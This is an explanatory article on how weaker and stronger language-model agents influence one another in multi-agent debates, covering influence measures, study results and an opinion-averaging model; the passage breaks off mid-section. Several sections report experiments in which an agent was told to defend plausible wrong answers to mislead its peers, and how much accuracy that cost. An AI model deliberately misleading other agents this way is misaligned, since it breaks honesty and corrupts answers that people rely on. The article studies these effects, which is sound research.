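# Why less capable agents can steer mixed-capability AI collectives

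## What is a mixed-capability AI collective, and how is influence in it measured?

A mixed-capability AI collective is a group of AI agents that exchange messages about a task and differ in how accurately each would do it alone. An agent is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, together with the instructions and tools it needs to work through a job in several steps. It may send messages to a person or to another agent, which can be a copy of the same model or a different one. Ideally, such a group would do at least as well as its best member, the agent that is most accurate alone. Groups often fall short of that, and a possible explanation is that the less capable members pull the more capable ones towards their own answers. How often this happens depends a good deal on how influence is defined.

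People usually mix models to save money, since strong models are expensive to run and much of a long job is routine. They also hope that different models will make different mistakes and catch one another's. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Advisor tool* gives an example of mixing models to save money. In its opening example, the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 does the task and may consult the more capable Claude Opus 5.5. When it does, Anthropic's servers pass the transcript so far to Opus, which has no tools of its own and returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sonnet reads the advice and continues the task. This saves money because Opus never writes out the full result. It also leaves Sonnet in control of both when to consult Opus and what to do with the advice.

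### One debate, step by step

Most experiments on influence use a simpler arrangement called multi-agent debate, in which agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise over one or more rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses a standard version. One of its sample questions, from a collection of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, is how many guests a party must have for two venues to cost the same. One venue charges a flat $200 plus $5 a guest for food, and the other charges $25 a guest with food included. The answer is 10, because 200 + 5 × 10 = 25 × 10, but anyone who forgets the $5 food charge will get 8.

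Suppose three agents, A, B and C, answer this question, and B and C forget the food. In the opening round, each agent receives only the question and replies with a short summary of its reasoning and a number. A answers 10, while B and C answer 8. A vote at this point would give 8.

The program that runs the debate then copies each agent's reply into the other two agents' next prompts. If the replies are too long to fit, another call to the model condenses them. Each prompt includes an instruction to use the others' reasoning as additional advice, examine the agent's own solution along with theirs, and give an updated answer. All three agents revise at the same time. B may notice the food in A's working and change to 10, while A may see that it is outnumbered two to one and change to 8. Any change of answer between two rounds is a flip. B's flip from wrong to right is a recovery, and A's flip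 from right to wrong is a corruption.

The exchange then repeats. Wynn and colleagues ran two rounds, and other experimenters run four. After the last round, the program determines the group's answer by majority vote over the final answers.

In a common variant, the agents speak in turn. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents speak once per round for four rounds, so each debate ran to twelve messages. Only the first message is independent of the others, which matters for measurement because an agent's opening message may already reflect what it has just read.

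### Stronger and weaker at what?

Capability is relative to a task. Here, the stronger agent is the one that is more accurate on the task when working alone, and the weaker agent is the one that is less accurate. Size and reputation are poor substitutes for this measure. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 262 hard competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), solved about 58% of them, while Llama-70B, ten times its size, solved 44%. The smaller model is therefore the stronger agent on these problems, under a scoring rule that counted missing or unreadable answers as wrong.

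Even on a fixed task, accuracy is only an average, so it doesn't show which questions an agent gets right. Suppose a stronger agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker one answers 60. If the weaker agent's 60 all fall within the stronger agent's 80, it can't correct any of the stronger agent's mistakes. But if the two make mistakes independently, the weaker agent will be right on about 12 of the 20 questions the stronger one misses. Real pairs of models lie somewhere between these cases. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, two weaker agents averaging 41% alone and one stronger agent averaging 62% reached 66% together, even in the less favourable of two speaking orders, so the weaker agents evidently contributed something.

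So a group that sometimes sides with its weaker member is not necessarily making a mistake. "Steering" should be equally neutral. An agent steers a group when it moves the outcome towards its own initial position, whether or not it intends to and whether or not that position is right.

### Four measures of influence

Influence is how much an agent's initial position determines the final position of the other agents or the group. Researchers have measured it in at least four ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

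**Recovery and corruption rates.** The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that turn right after an exchange, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that turn wrong. If an agent starts with accuracy *a*, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × corruption rate.

A stronger agent therefore has more accuracy to lose from interacting with other agents than a weaker one does. If an agent starts at 80% accuracy, a 10% recovery rate adds 2 percentage points and a 10% corruption rate removes 8. If it starts at 40%, the same rates add 6 points and remove 4.

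Some flips would happen whoever the other agents were. To account for this, Nilayam and colleagues group two copies of one model with a single different model, then compare the two copies' flips with those in a group of three copies. The difference is the newcomer's contribution. In one of their tests, on questions that require putting several facts together, the newcomer was about 11 points less accurate than the model it joined. It raised recovery by 9.67 points and corruption by 9.25, and accuracy hardly changed. The weaker agent had a large influence in both directions, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

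These rates can be calculated only when the right answer is known. They also don't show whose answer an agent has adopted. For example, agent A might switch from 10 to 12 when every other agent has said 8.

Xu and colleagues measure influence without regard to which answer is correct. They record what each side answers alone, before any debate, and keep only the questions on which the two sides differ and the group finally adopts one of their answers. An agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the group adopts its answer.

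Suppose the two sides disagree on 40 of 100 questions. After the debate, the group gives the weaker side's answer on 16, the stronger side's on 20, and an answer that neither side held at the start on the remaining 4. The measure excludes those 4 because neither side's answer won. The weaker side's share is therefore 16/36, or 44%, and the stronger side's is 20/36, or 56%.

The meaning of a 44% share for the weaker side depends on how many agents are on each side and which side was right. In a group of two weaker agents and one stronger, where the weaker two agree and nobody changes an answer, the weaker side wins every disagreement by majority. A share of 44% then means that the stronger agent persuaded the others more often than not. With two stronger agents and one weaker, the weaker side would win nothing if nobody changed an answer, so 44% would be remarkable. If the weaker side had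 the correct answer on all 16 of the questions it won, the group did well to follow it. If it had the correct answer on none of them, the group gained nothing by following it and lost a point wherever the stronger side had been right. The share alone does not distinguish these cases, so the recovery and corruption rates are needed as well.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures influence in a task with no right answer, a naming game in which agents have to agree on a label and no label is better than another. The standard population has 24 agents, made up of eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family. Each agent has a memory of the last 20 labels it heard, which the experimenters initially fill with a meaningless five-letter string unique to its model. They then repeatedly pick a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker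 says one label, and the listener adds it to its memory and drops the oldest. Over many encounters the population comes to agree on one label. A model's influence is the fraction of trials in which its label wins, and with three labels, chance is one third.

The naming game is useful for measuring influence because it has no right answer, so no model can win by being right. This also limits what the game can show about weaker agents. "Stronger" here means larger or better on standard tests, not more accurate at the task. In all seven model families that Minegishi and colleagues tried, the large model's label won most often. This is evidence of how large models influence small ones when there is no right answer, but it doesn't show what happens between an agent that knows the answer and one that does not.

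**Weight on initial opinions.** The three measures so far record only which option an agent chooses. A fourth uses how strongly each agent favours each option. It relies on the Friedkin–Johnsen model from mathematical sociology, set out in *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), in which each agent's final opinion is a weighted average of all the agents' initial opinions. An agent's influence is the weight on its initial opinion. Suppose the stronger agent begins by giving the right option a probability of 0.9, the weaker agent gives it 0.2, and both finish at 0.41. The weights are then 0.3 for the stronger agent and 0.7 for the weaker, since 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. This measure doesn't require a vote, and it detects shifts in opinion that are too small to change an agent's answer.

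This approach requires finding out what an agent believes, which is difficult. Experimenters can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers or ask it how confident it is, but *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) warns that the two can differ and that neither measures belief directly. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that discussions among five copies of the same model largely follow the Friedkin–Johnsen pattern, except when the model is Mistral Large. However, a weighted average always lies within the range of the values averaged, so no set of weights can describe a discussion in which two agents start at 0.2 and 0.9 and both end at 0.95. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) objects to averaging models for this reason.

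### Winning, diluting and doing damage

A mixed group can do worse than its best member for three different reasons, so a poor result doesn't by itself show that the weaker agents led the stronger one astray. The party venues example illustrates all three.

The stronger agent, A, may adopt the initial answer of the weaker agent, B. For example, A starts with 10, reads B's argument for 8, and changes its answer to 8.

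The weaker agents may dilute the answer without influencing anyone's opinion. If A answers 10 throughout and B and C answer 8 throughout, the vote goes to 8 because the voting rule gives equal weight to unequal agents. This effect can be large. Wynn and colleagues tested a group of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, while a vote among the three scored 57.8% before discussion and 63.4% after it. The group finished 19 points below its best member, but it was already 25 points below before discussion. Discussion therefore did not cause the loss and may have reduced it, though the standard errors are two to three points, so the improvement is less certain than the loss.

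Finally, discussion may lead a group to worse answers even when no weaker agent is present. If B and C were replaced with two more copies of A, and two of the three began with 10 and one with 8, all three might still end at 8. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) studied three copies of one model, without an adversary or new evidence, and found that debate can overturn a correct majority as well as fix a wrong one. In the experiments of Wynn and colleagues, the accuracy of three copies of Mistral-7B on MMLU fell from 33.6% to 24.4% after they discussed their answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) looked at 100 mathematics problems that agents running Ministral solved when each checked its own work in isolation, but failed when they debated. In 96 of them at least one agent had the right answer in the first round of debate, and in 56 a majority did.

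Separating the three requires the right comparisons. A vote before discussion isolates dilution. To isolate the effect of talk, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had the same agents reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's replies. Across three models, the rate of unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after solitary reflection, although every group consisted of identical copies. Solitary reflection controls for extra time to think. Nilayam and colleagues use a group of identical copies that do talk, which also controls for the effect of talking to equals and so comes closer to isolating what an unequal partner adds. Even then, a rise in corruption among the stronger agents is evidence of the weaker agent's influence only if they switched to its answers.

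## Do weaker agents really steer stronger ones?

Weaker agents sometimes pull stronger ones towards their answers, including wrong ones. In most experiments, though, stronger agents influence weaker ones more than the reverse. The exceptions mostly involve a stronger agent facing a majority of weaker ones, or questions where a right answer is hard to tell from a wrong one.

### Mixed groups that lost accuracy

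Wynn and colleagues tested groups of mixed ability and found that discussion often made them worse, although there was some theoretical reason to expect such groups to do well. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu analysed debate mathematically and concluded that minority agents tend to adopt the majority's answer, right or wrong, and that differences in ability should improve the result.

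The experimenters formed all ten possible groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, allowing several copies of the same model. Each group answered 100 random questions from each of MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They did this with five random seeds, the starting values that fix a program's random choices. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 75% on CommonsenseQA, 83% on MMLU and 93% on GSM8K. In the same order, Llama scored 57%, 56% and 76%, and Mistral scored 42%, 34% and 34%.

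The table gives the change in each group's accuracy, in percentage points, between a vote before discussion and a vote after it.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
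| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

The group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals shows the harm people fear from weaker members. Its accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.8% before discussion to 58.8% after it. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so voting had already lowered accuracy by about 17 points before discussion lowered it by another 7. Accuracy also fell in a group where stronger agents were the majority. Two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral went from 82.8% to 80.8%, though a drop that small is within the margin of error.

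Wynn and colleagues also counted how often agents abandoned right answers. An agent was most likely to do so when neither of the others agreed with it, as when one GPT-4o-mini faces two Mistrals that share a wrong answer. Agents that kept a right answer through the first round gave it up more readily in the second. The experimenters then told agents to maximise a payoff they would earn for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong, which in many cases became more common. On GSM8K, the strongest model, GPT-4o-mini, and the weakest, Mistral, were both far less likely than Llama to abandon a right answer, so resistance did not simply rise with ability.

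Discussion improved 6 of the 21 mixed-group results in the table and worsened the other 15. Four of the gains were on GSM8K. A group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K, even though the weaker agents were the majority.

Groups with no weaker members also lost accuracy, which is a bigger problem for the idea that weaker members did the damage. Groups of identical copies did worse after discussion in six of nine cases. Each model fills a third of the places in both the mixed and the identical groups, so the averages are comparable. On CommonsenseQA, both kinds of group lost 3.4 points on average. On MMLU, mixed groups lost 3.2 points and identical ones 4.1, and on GSM8K neither average moved by more than half a point. On average, discussion did no more harm to mixed groups than to identical ones.

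Some weaker members may still have done harm that the averages don't show. A group of three Llamas lost 3.4 to 4.4 points on the three collections, while a group with a Mistral in place of one Llama lost 6.8 to 8.2. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction. But group accuracy doesn't show which model influenced which. The Llamas may have adopted Mistral's wrong answers, or Mistral may have given up right answers that had been deciding the vote.

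### A contest with no right answer

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from the naming game of Minegishi and colleagues, in which models of different sizes each start with their own meaningless label. To speak, an agent picks one label from a prompt that lists the candidates in random order and shows the labels the agent has heard. The prompt includes no instruction to agree and no offer of a reward. The agents exchange no reasons, so they can't win each other over with better arguments. A trial lasts up to 1,440 encounters, or about 60 turns as speaker for each of the 24 agents.

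The experimenters ran 108 trials with each of seven model families: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5, Claude 5, Gemini and Gemma 4. In all seven, the large model's label won most often, the medium model's second most often and the small model's least often.

In contests between two models, with 12 agents each, the larger model won most of the 48 trials per pair. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini in 67% of trials, and the largest Gemma 4 model beat the smallest equally often. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 81%, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model beat the medium one in 83%. Chance would give 50%. The smaller model still won over the population in a sixth to a third of trials. When three models of nearly equal size from different families competed, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, fairly close to the one third expected by chance.

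Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage to what they call assertion strength, which is how strongly an agent favours whichever label is most common in its memory. Suppose there are two labels, and one of them fills a share *m* of an agent's memory. In their account, the agent says that label with probability

*m* + *w* × *m*(1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1),

where *w* is its assertion strength. If *w* is 0, the agent says each label as often as it remembers it. If *w* is positive, it exaggerates the majority. For example, when one label makes up 60% of the memory, an agent with *w* = 0 says it 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma 4 model has a *w* of 2.52 and says it 72% of the time, while the largest has a *w* of 3.44 and says it 77% of the time.

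These differences add up over hundreds of encounters. The larger model's agents keep repeating their label as long as it dominates their memories. The smaller model's agents are less consistent, so they spread their own label less and adopt the other more easily. If a different label comes to dominate the larger model's agents' memories, they assert that one just as strongly, so they are not quite holding on to their first choice.

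In the three families whose model sizes are public, assertion strength rises with size. The experimenters suspect this is because larger models are better at picking up patterns from the text they are given. However, they estimated assertion strength from the same games it is supposed to explain. Their method also failed to separate large from medium models in the families available only through a company's servers. The theory fits poorly in the 7 to 9% of trials the small models won.

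In the game, both sides have equal numbers and being right brings no advantage, yet larger models still lead. This is evidence against a general tendency for less capable agents to prevail.

### How much a partner's ability is worth

When a task has right answers, a stronger agent can also give more of them. Nilayam and colleagues measured how much of this advantage the other agents gain, using their design of two copies of one model and one newcomer. They tested nine combinations, each made up of two models and a mathematics task.

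Their explanation has two parts. The capability gap is the newcomer's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model it joins. Reception is the chance that an agent which starts out wrong becomes right after one exchange, given that the newcomer was right from the start. The gain is the rise in the two copies' accuracy after the first exchange, minus the corresponding rise in a group of three copies. If the gap is positive,

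gain ≈ κ × capability gap × reception,

where κ is a scaling factor of about 1.09, estimated from the data. If the gap is zero or negative, the predicted gain is roughly zero.

The largest gain came when GPT-OSS-120B joined two copies of Llama-70B. GPT-OSS-120B was 36 points more accurate, and the Llamas adopted 71% of the right answers that it had and they lacked. The formula gives 1.09 × 36 × 0.71, or about 28 points, which matches the measured gain. Across the six combinations with a stronger newcomer, the gain ranged from 3.6 to 28.2 points and averaged 9.6. Across the three with a weaker newcomer, it ranged from −0.1 to 1.0 and averaged 0.5, so in these combinations the weaker partner barely changed the stronger agents' accuracy.

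The formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gains, while the capability gap alone accounts for 78%. Reception's apparent importance depends almost entirely on one test of two very small models, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, on 100 questions. Without that test, the gap alone accounts for 99%. Nilayam and colleagues also acknowledge that part of the fit is built in. If the stronger model gets right nearly everything that the weaker one does, the gap is close to the share of questions on which the stronger model can help.

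A fairer test kept Qwen-7B as the receiving model and changed only the newcomer. The gain was 7.9 points with Gemma-3-12B, which was 9 points more accurate than Qwen, and 16.9 points with GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points more accurate than Qwen. Reception hardly changed, at 62% and 60%. The experimenters had predicted a gain of 15.1 points with GPT-OSS, using the reception measured with Gemma and without adjusting the formula to the new data.

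### Who gives way to whom

A small net gain could mean that the stronger agents ignored the newcomer, or that they followed it to right and wrong answers about equally often. The records of Nilayam and colleagues distinguish these explanations. Three pairs of models took part in both arrangements, so each model was the newcomer once and received the newcomer once. The table shows how often an agent changed its answer after the first exchange. "Corrected" covers cases in which the agent started wrong and its partner right, and "misled" covers the reverse.

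| Pair (stronger first) and task | Stronger agent corrected | Stronger agent misled | Weaker agent corrected | Weaker agent misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-7B, competition mathematics | 15% | 6% | 62% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 33% | 8% | 83% | 24% |
| Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, GSM8K | 37% | 6% | 79% | 84% |

In all three pairs, the weaker agent changed its answer far more readily than the stronger one, whether the change corrected an error or introduced one. The difference was largest between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, even though their accuracy on GSM8K differs by only about 5 points when they work alone. Llama gave up a right answer 84% of the time when Qwen was wrong, while Qwen did so only 6% of the time when Llama was wrong. So a small gap in accuracy can accompany a large gap in how readily agents change their answers. In these mathematics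 tests, wrong answers spread mainly from the stronger agent to the weaker.

### Much influence, little net effect

The result was different on MuSiQue, the multi-fact questions mentioned earlier. Nilayam and colleagues grouped Qwen-7B with two copies of Gemma-3-12B, which was about 11 points more accurate, and tested them on 300 of these questions. Adding the weaker model raised recovery and corruption almost equally.

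The two Gemmas gave 600 opening answers in total. In 64 cases Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, and Gemma then switched to the right answer in 40 (62.5%). When both were wrong, Gemma found the right answer by itself only 5% of the time, so most of the 40 corrections evidently came from Qwen. In 131 cases Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, and Gemma gave up its right answer in 31 (24%).

Gemma gained 40 correct answers and lost 31, a net gain of 9 out of 600, or 1.5 percentage points. After including all other flips and subtracting the change in a group of three Gemmas, the estimated gain was 1.17 points, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 5.0. Despite the small net gain, Gemma switched between right and wrong in 71 of the 195 cases where only one of the two models started out right.

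These numbers also show why a stronger agent has to be selective. Gemma was right and Qwen wrong in 131 cases, and the reverse was true in 64. To break even, Gemma had to be about twice as likely to accept Qwen's right answers as its wrong ones. It was 2.6 times as likely, so it came out slightly ahead. A larger capability gap generally makes this harder, since a much weaker partner offers fewer corrections and more mistakes.

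The two models had a similar gap in competition mathematics, about 10 points in Gemma's favour, but there Gemma accepted only 15% of Qwen's right answers and gave up only 6% of its own. The task therefore matters a great deal, even when the models and the gap between them stay much the same. MuSiQue was a single run with one pair of models, so it is unclear how many other tasks resemble it.

### Outnumbered stronger agents

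In the tests with a weaker newcomer, the stronger agents had the majority and supported each other, because two copies of one model nearly always gave the same first answer. Nilayam and colleagues also tested a stronger newcomer, which was in the minority, and tracked its accuracy over four rounds of revision.

Grouped with two copies of Llama-70B, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 80.4% to 77.3%, while the Llamas rose from 44% to 71%. In a group of its own copies, GPT-OSS stayed at about 81%. The weaker pair lowered the stronger agent's score by a few points but gained far more from working with it. GPT-OSS also finished about 3 points lower beside two copies of GPT-4.1 than among its own copies.

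Gemma-2B's accuracy fell from 61% to 49% when it was grouped with two Llama-1Bs, which started and ended at 41.5%. The group ended with a correct majority on only 42% of questions. On 30% of questions, at least one member started with the right answer but the group did not end with a correct majority. Of all the results here, this looks most like weaker agents dragging down a stronger one, but it comes from a single run of 100 questions. The accuracy figures also don't show whether Gemma adopted the Llamas' answers or made new mistakes.

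### Partners that defend a wrong answer

Nilayam and colleagues tested whether a weaker agent would have more influence if it set out to mislead. They instructed the newcomer to defend a plausible wrong answer in every round. In the three mathematics combinations with a weaker newcomer, this raised the corruption rate in the first exchange by only 0.4 points on average, compared with a group of three copies. In the six with a stronger newcomer, it raised the rate by 10.2 points.

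An earlier companion study, *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), shows how much damage a capable agent can do. It had GPT-OSS-120B debate competition mathematics problems with two copies of Llama-70B. After the last round, the Llamas' accuracy was 71% with an honest GPT-OSS and 22% with one that defended wrong answers, compared with 42% for Llamas that debated only among themselves.

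The study's main measure is the share of changed answers that end up wrong, including changes from one wrong answer to another. In the first exchange, this share was 89% among three Llamas, 35% with an honest GPT-OSS and 90% with a misleading one. Although the share was similar with the misleading partner and among the Llamas alone, the number of changes that ended up wrong was more than three times as high with that partner, because the Llamas changed 44% of their answers instead of 12%.

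But a misleading agent doesn't need to be more capable than the others to do harm. The same study replaced one of three Llama-70Bs with another Llama-70B that defended wrong answers. Among questions that all the honest agents had right at the start, the share on which at least one of them finished wrong rose from 14% to 31%. The same change to a group of GPT-4.1s raised the share only from 8.7% to 9.1% on these problems, but from 0.4% to 7.3% on the science problems in SciBench.

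The quality of the argument seemed to matter little. When the misleading GPT-4.1 gave a bare wrong answer, the honest agents ended up wrong on 7.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The figure was 5.4% after a confident assertion, 5.8% after a short rationale and 10.0% after an elaborate false derivation. With 100 questions for each version, Nilayam and colleagues saw no consistent trend. They also note that these arguments contained errors that were easy to check, so more skilful deception might work better.

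Nilayam and colleagues report that on MuSiQue, the harm from a misleading agent grew with repeated exchanges. A Qwen-7B that defended wrong answers had no clear effect on the two stronger Gemmas in the first exchange, but by the last round the Gemmas were 4.5 points less accurate than they would have been among themselves. The misleading Qwen raised corruption in the first exchange by only 2.7 points, compared with 9.3 for the honest one. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may be chance. But an honest weaker agent tends to make its mistakes on hard questions, where the stronger agent's right answer may also be less secure, while an agent that is wrong about everything gives many of its wrong answers on questions the stronger agent finds easy.

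### Why the experiments disagree

Several differences between the experiments help to explain why harmful steering appears in some and hardly at all in others. One is how easily an agent can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In mathematics, an agent can often check another's working, and in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues the mixed groups lost nothing on average on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They did worst on CommonsenseQA, where several options may sound plausible and there is little working to check. The contrast between mathematics and MuSiQue also fits this explanation, though none of these experiments varied how checkable the answers were while holding everything else fixed. In the naming game there is nothing to check, and larger models still lead, so the lack of a check may remove the benefit of being right but isn't enough by itself to make the weaker agent lead.

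The number of agents on each side matters too. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often models adopt a wrong answer after seeing the answers of seven peers. With no allies, the rate was 28% for models of up to 4 billion parameters, 10% for models of 7 to 14 billion, and 7% for models of 27 billion or more. The smallest models still conformed 25% of the time with two allies, and their rate fell to 3.5% only when four of the seven peers were allies. The largest models conformed less with each added ally, reaching 1.3% with three.

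If so, small models should be especially vulnerable when they are in the minority. In that position, Gemma-2B lost 12 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost only about 3. It also explains why a lone weaker newcomer had so little effect in mathematics. However, size isn't the same as accuracy on a given task, and only two models in that experiment were in the smallest class.

The most worrying results come largely from small or old models. Wynn and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, two of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The collapse of Gemma-2B involved models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the MuSiQue test used models of 7 and 12 billion. The mathematics tests of Nilayam and colleagues include larger models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and in those tests the stronger agents mostly resisted the weaker ones' influence. The naming game includes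 GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5, but it has no right answers. None of these experiments pairs a leading model from late 2026 with a weaker partner on questions with known answers.

The direction of influence can change even between the same two models. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studied conversations about factual and subjective questions. Smaller models deferred to larger ones most of the time. They still mostly did when the experimenters rotated the answers, but larger models gave way more often. Instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model how to behave, could also change how the agents handled disagreement. Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that speaking order matters too. A stronger agent may also compromise without being persuaded, and tests that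 only mark answers right or wrong can't distinguish the two.

Models also differ in how readily they change their minds on questions with no agreed answer, where accuracy can't show which model is stronger. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 forum posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly. The pairs agreed at once on between 53% and 66% of the posts. On the rest, some models abandoned their first verdict much more often than others.

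## How can stubbornness and confidence outweigh competence?

When two agents disagree, they tend to finish near the starting position of the one less willing to move, even if the other is more accurate. The Friedkin–Johnsen averaging model can be used to calculate how much influence a stubborn but less accurate agent can gain.

### The Friedkin–Johnsen model, term by term

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced the model in the 1990s to describe how people influence one another. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments with small and medium-sized groups support it. For a language model, a belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. After each exchange, an agent's new belief is

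γ × initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × peers' beliefs].

The initial belief is the agent's belief before it reads anyone else's answer. Its weight, γ, is the agent's stubbornness. An agent with a stubbornness of 1 never changes its belief, while an agent with a stubbornness of 0 gives its initial belief no more weight than any other belief it has since abandoned.

The current belief is the agent's opinion after the last exchange. Its weight depends on α and mainly slows changes in the agent's opinion, whereas stubbornness pulls the agent back towards its first opinion in every round, however far it has moved since.

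The last term is an average of the other agents' current beliefs, and it may give some of them more weight than others.

Suppose an agent first gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 and now gives it 0.6, while its peers average 0.3. If γ is 0.1 and α is 0.5, its next belief is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.49.

The weights in the formula add up to 1, so every new belief is an average of existing beliefs. An average of averages is still an average of the same starting points, so after any number of rounds, each agent's belief is an average of the initial beliefs. Further rounds change only the weights on those initial beliefs. These weights settle as long as every agent either has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or through others, by an agent that has some.

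### A stubborn weaker agent and a flexible stronger one

In a simple example, two agents put no weight on their current beliefs (α = 0). The stronger agent starts by giving the right answer a probability of 0.8 and has a stubbornness of 0.1. The weaker agent starts at 0.3 and has a stubbornness of 0.4. In each round, the stronger agent's belief becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × the weaker agent's previous belief. The weaker agent's belief becomes 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × the stronger agent's previous belief.

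| Round | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Eventually | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The beliefs swing back and forth at first because both agents revise at the same time and neither gives any weight to its own current belief. The final beliefs, S and W, satisfy S = 0.08 + 0.9W and W = 0.12 + 0.6S. Substituting the second equation into the first gives S = 0.188 + 0.54S, so S is about 0.41 and W about 0.37.

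Repeating the calculation with variables in place of the initial beliefs, 0.8 and 0.3, gives the weight of each. The stronger agent's final belief is 22% its own initial belief and 78% the weaker agent's. The weaker agent's final belief is 87% its own initial belief and 13% the stronger agent's. The weaker agent's initial belief therefore has an average weight of about 0.83. Discussion moves the group's average belief from 0.55 to about 0.39, so if the question has only two options, the group goes from favouring the right one to favouring the wrong one.

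With α = 0, the ratio of the weaker agent's weight to the stronger agent's is

γ_W(2 − γ_S) / γ_S(2 − γ_W),

which here is (0.4 × 1.9) / (0.1 × 1.6), or 4.75. Accuracy appears nowhere in this expression. The difference in stubbornness doesn't have to be large either. If the weaker agent's stubbornness were only 0.15, the group would still end just below 0.5. Nor does the result depend much on leaving out the current beliefs. If both agents had an α of 0.5, the weaker agent's weight would be 0.80 instead of 0.83.

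Now suppose the stronger agent has no stubbornness. Once beliefs stop changing, its belief equals the weaker agent's, so W = 0.12 + 0.6W and both agents end at 0.3. They would end there even if the stronger agent had started at 0.99. Its initial belief enters the discussion only once, and every later exchange dilutes it, while the weaker agent adds its own initial belief again in every round. The *Tutorial* has an example with four agents whose opinions start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. The agent at 0.6 never moves. In the version where the others have no stubbornness, all four end at 0.6.

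The beliefs approach these values if the discussion goes on indefinitely. After only a few rounds, the flexible agent still has some influence. If no agent is stubborn, the outcome depends on how fast each agent changes its belief and whom it listens to. That case may be realistic, since *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* found that discussions among copies of Qwen2.5 or DeepSeek V3 also fit the older DeGroot model, which is the same averaging rule without stubbornness.

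### What makes an agent influential

The formula doesn't determine which agents are stubborn in practice. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) investigated this by fitting the Friedkin–Johnsen model to real debates. Five agents discussed each question over five rounds, and each could read all the others' responses. They answered 300 questions from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 300 from BBQ (a test for social bias) and 100 from CommonsenseQA. Each agent gave its reasoning, an answer and a probability for every option.

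The experimenters used three models, GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, but all five agents in a group ran on the same model. They varied the agents through their prompts. Some groups mixed roles such as doctor, mathematician and careless student, others mixed communication styles or fields of expertise, and a neutral version added nothing.

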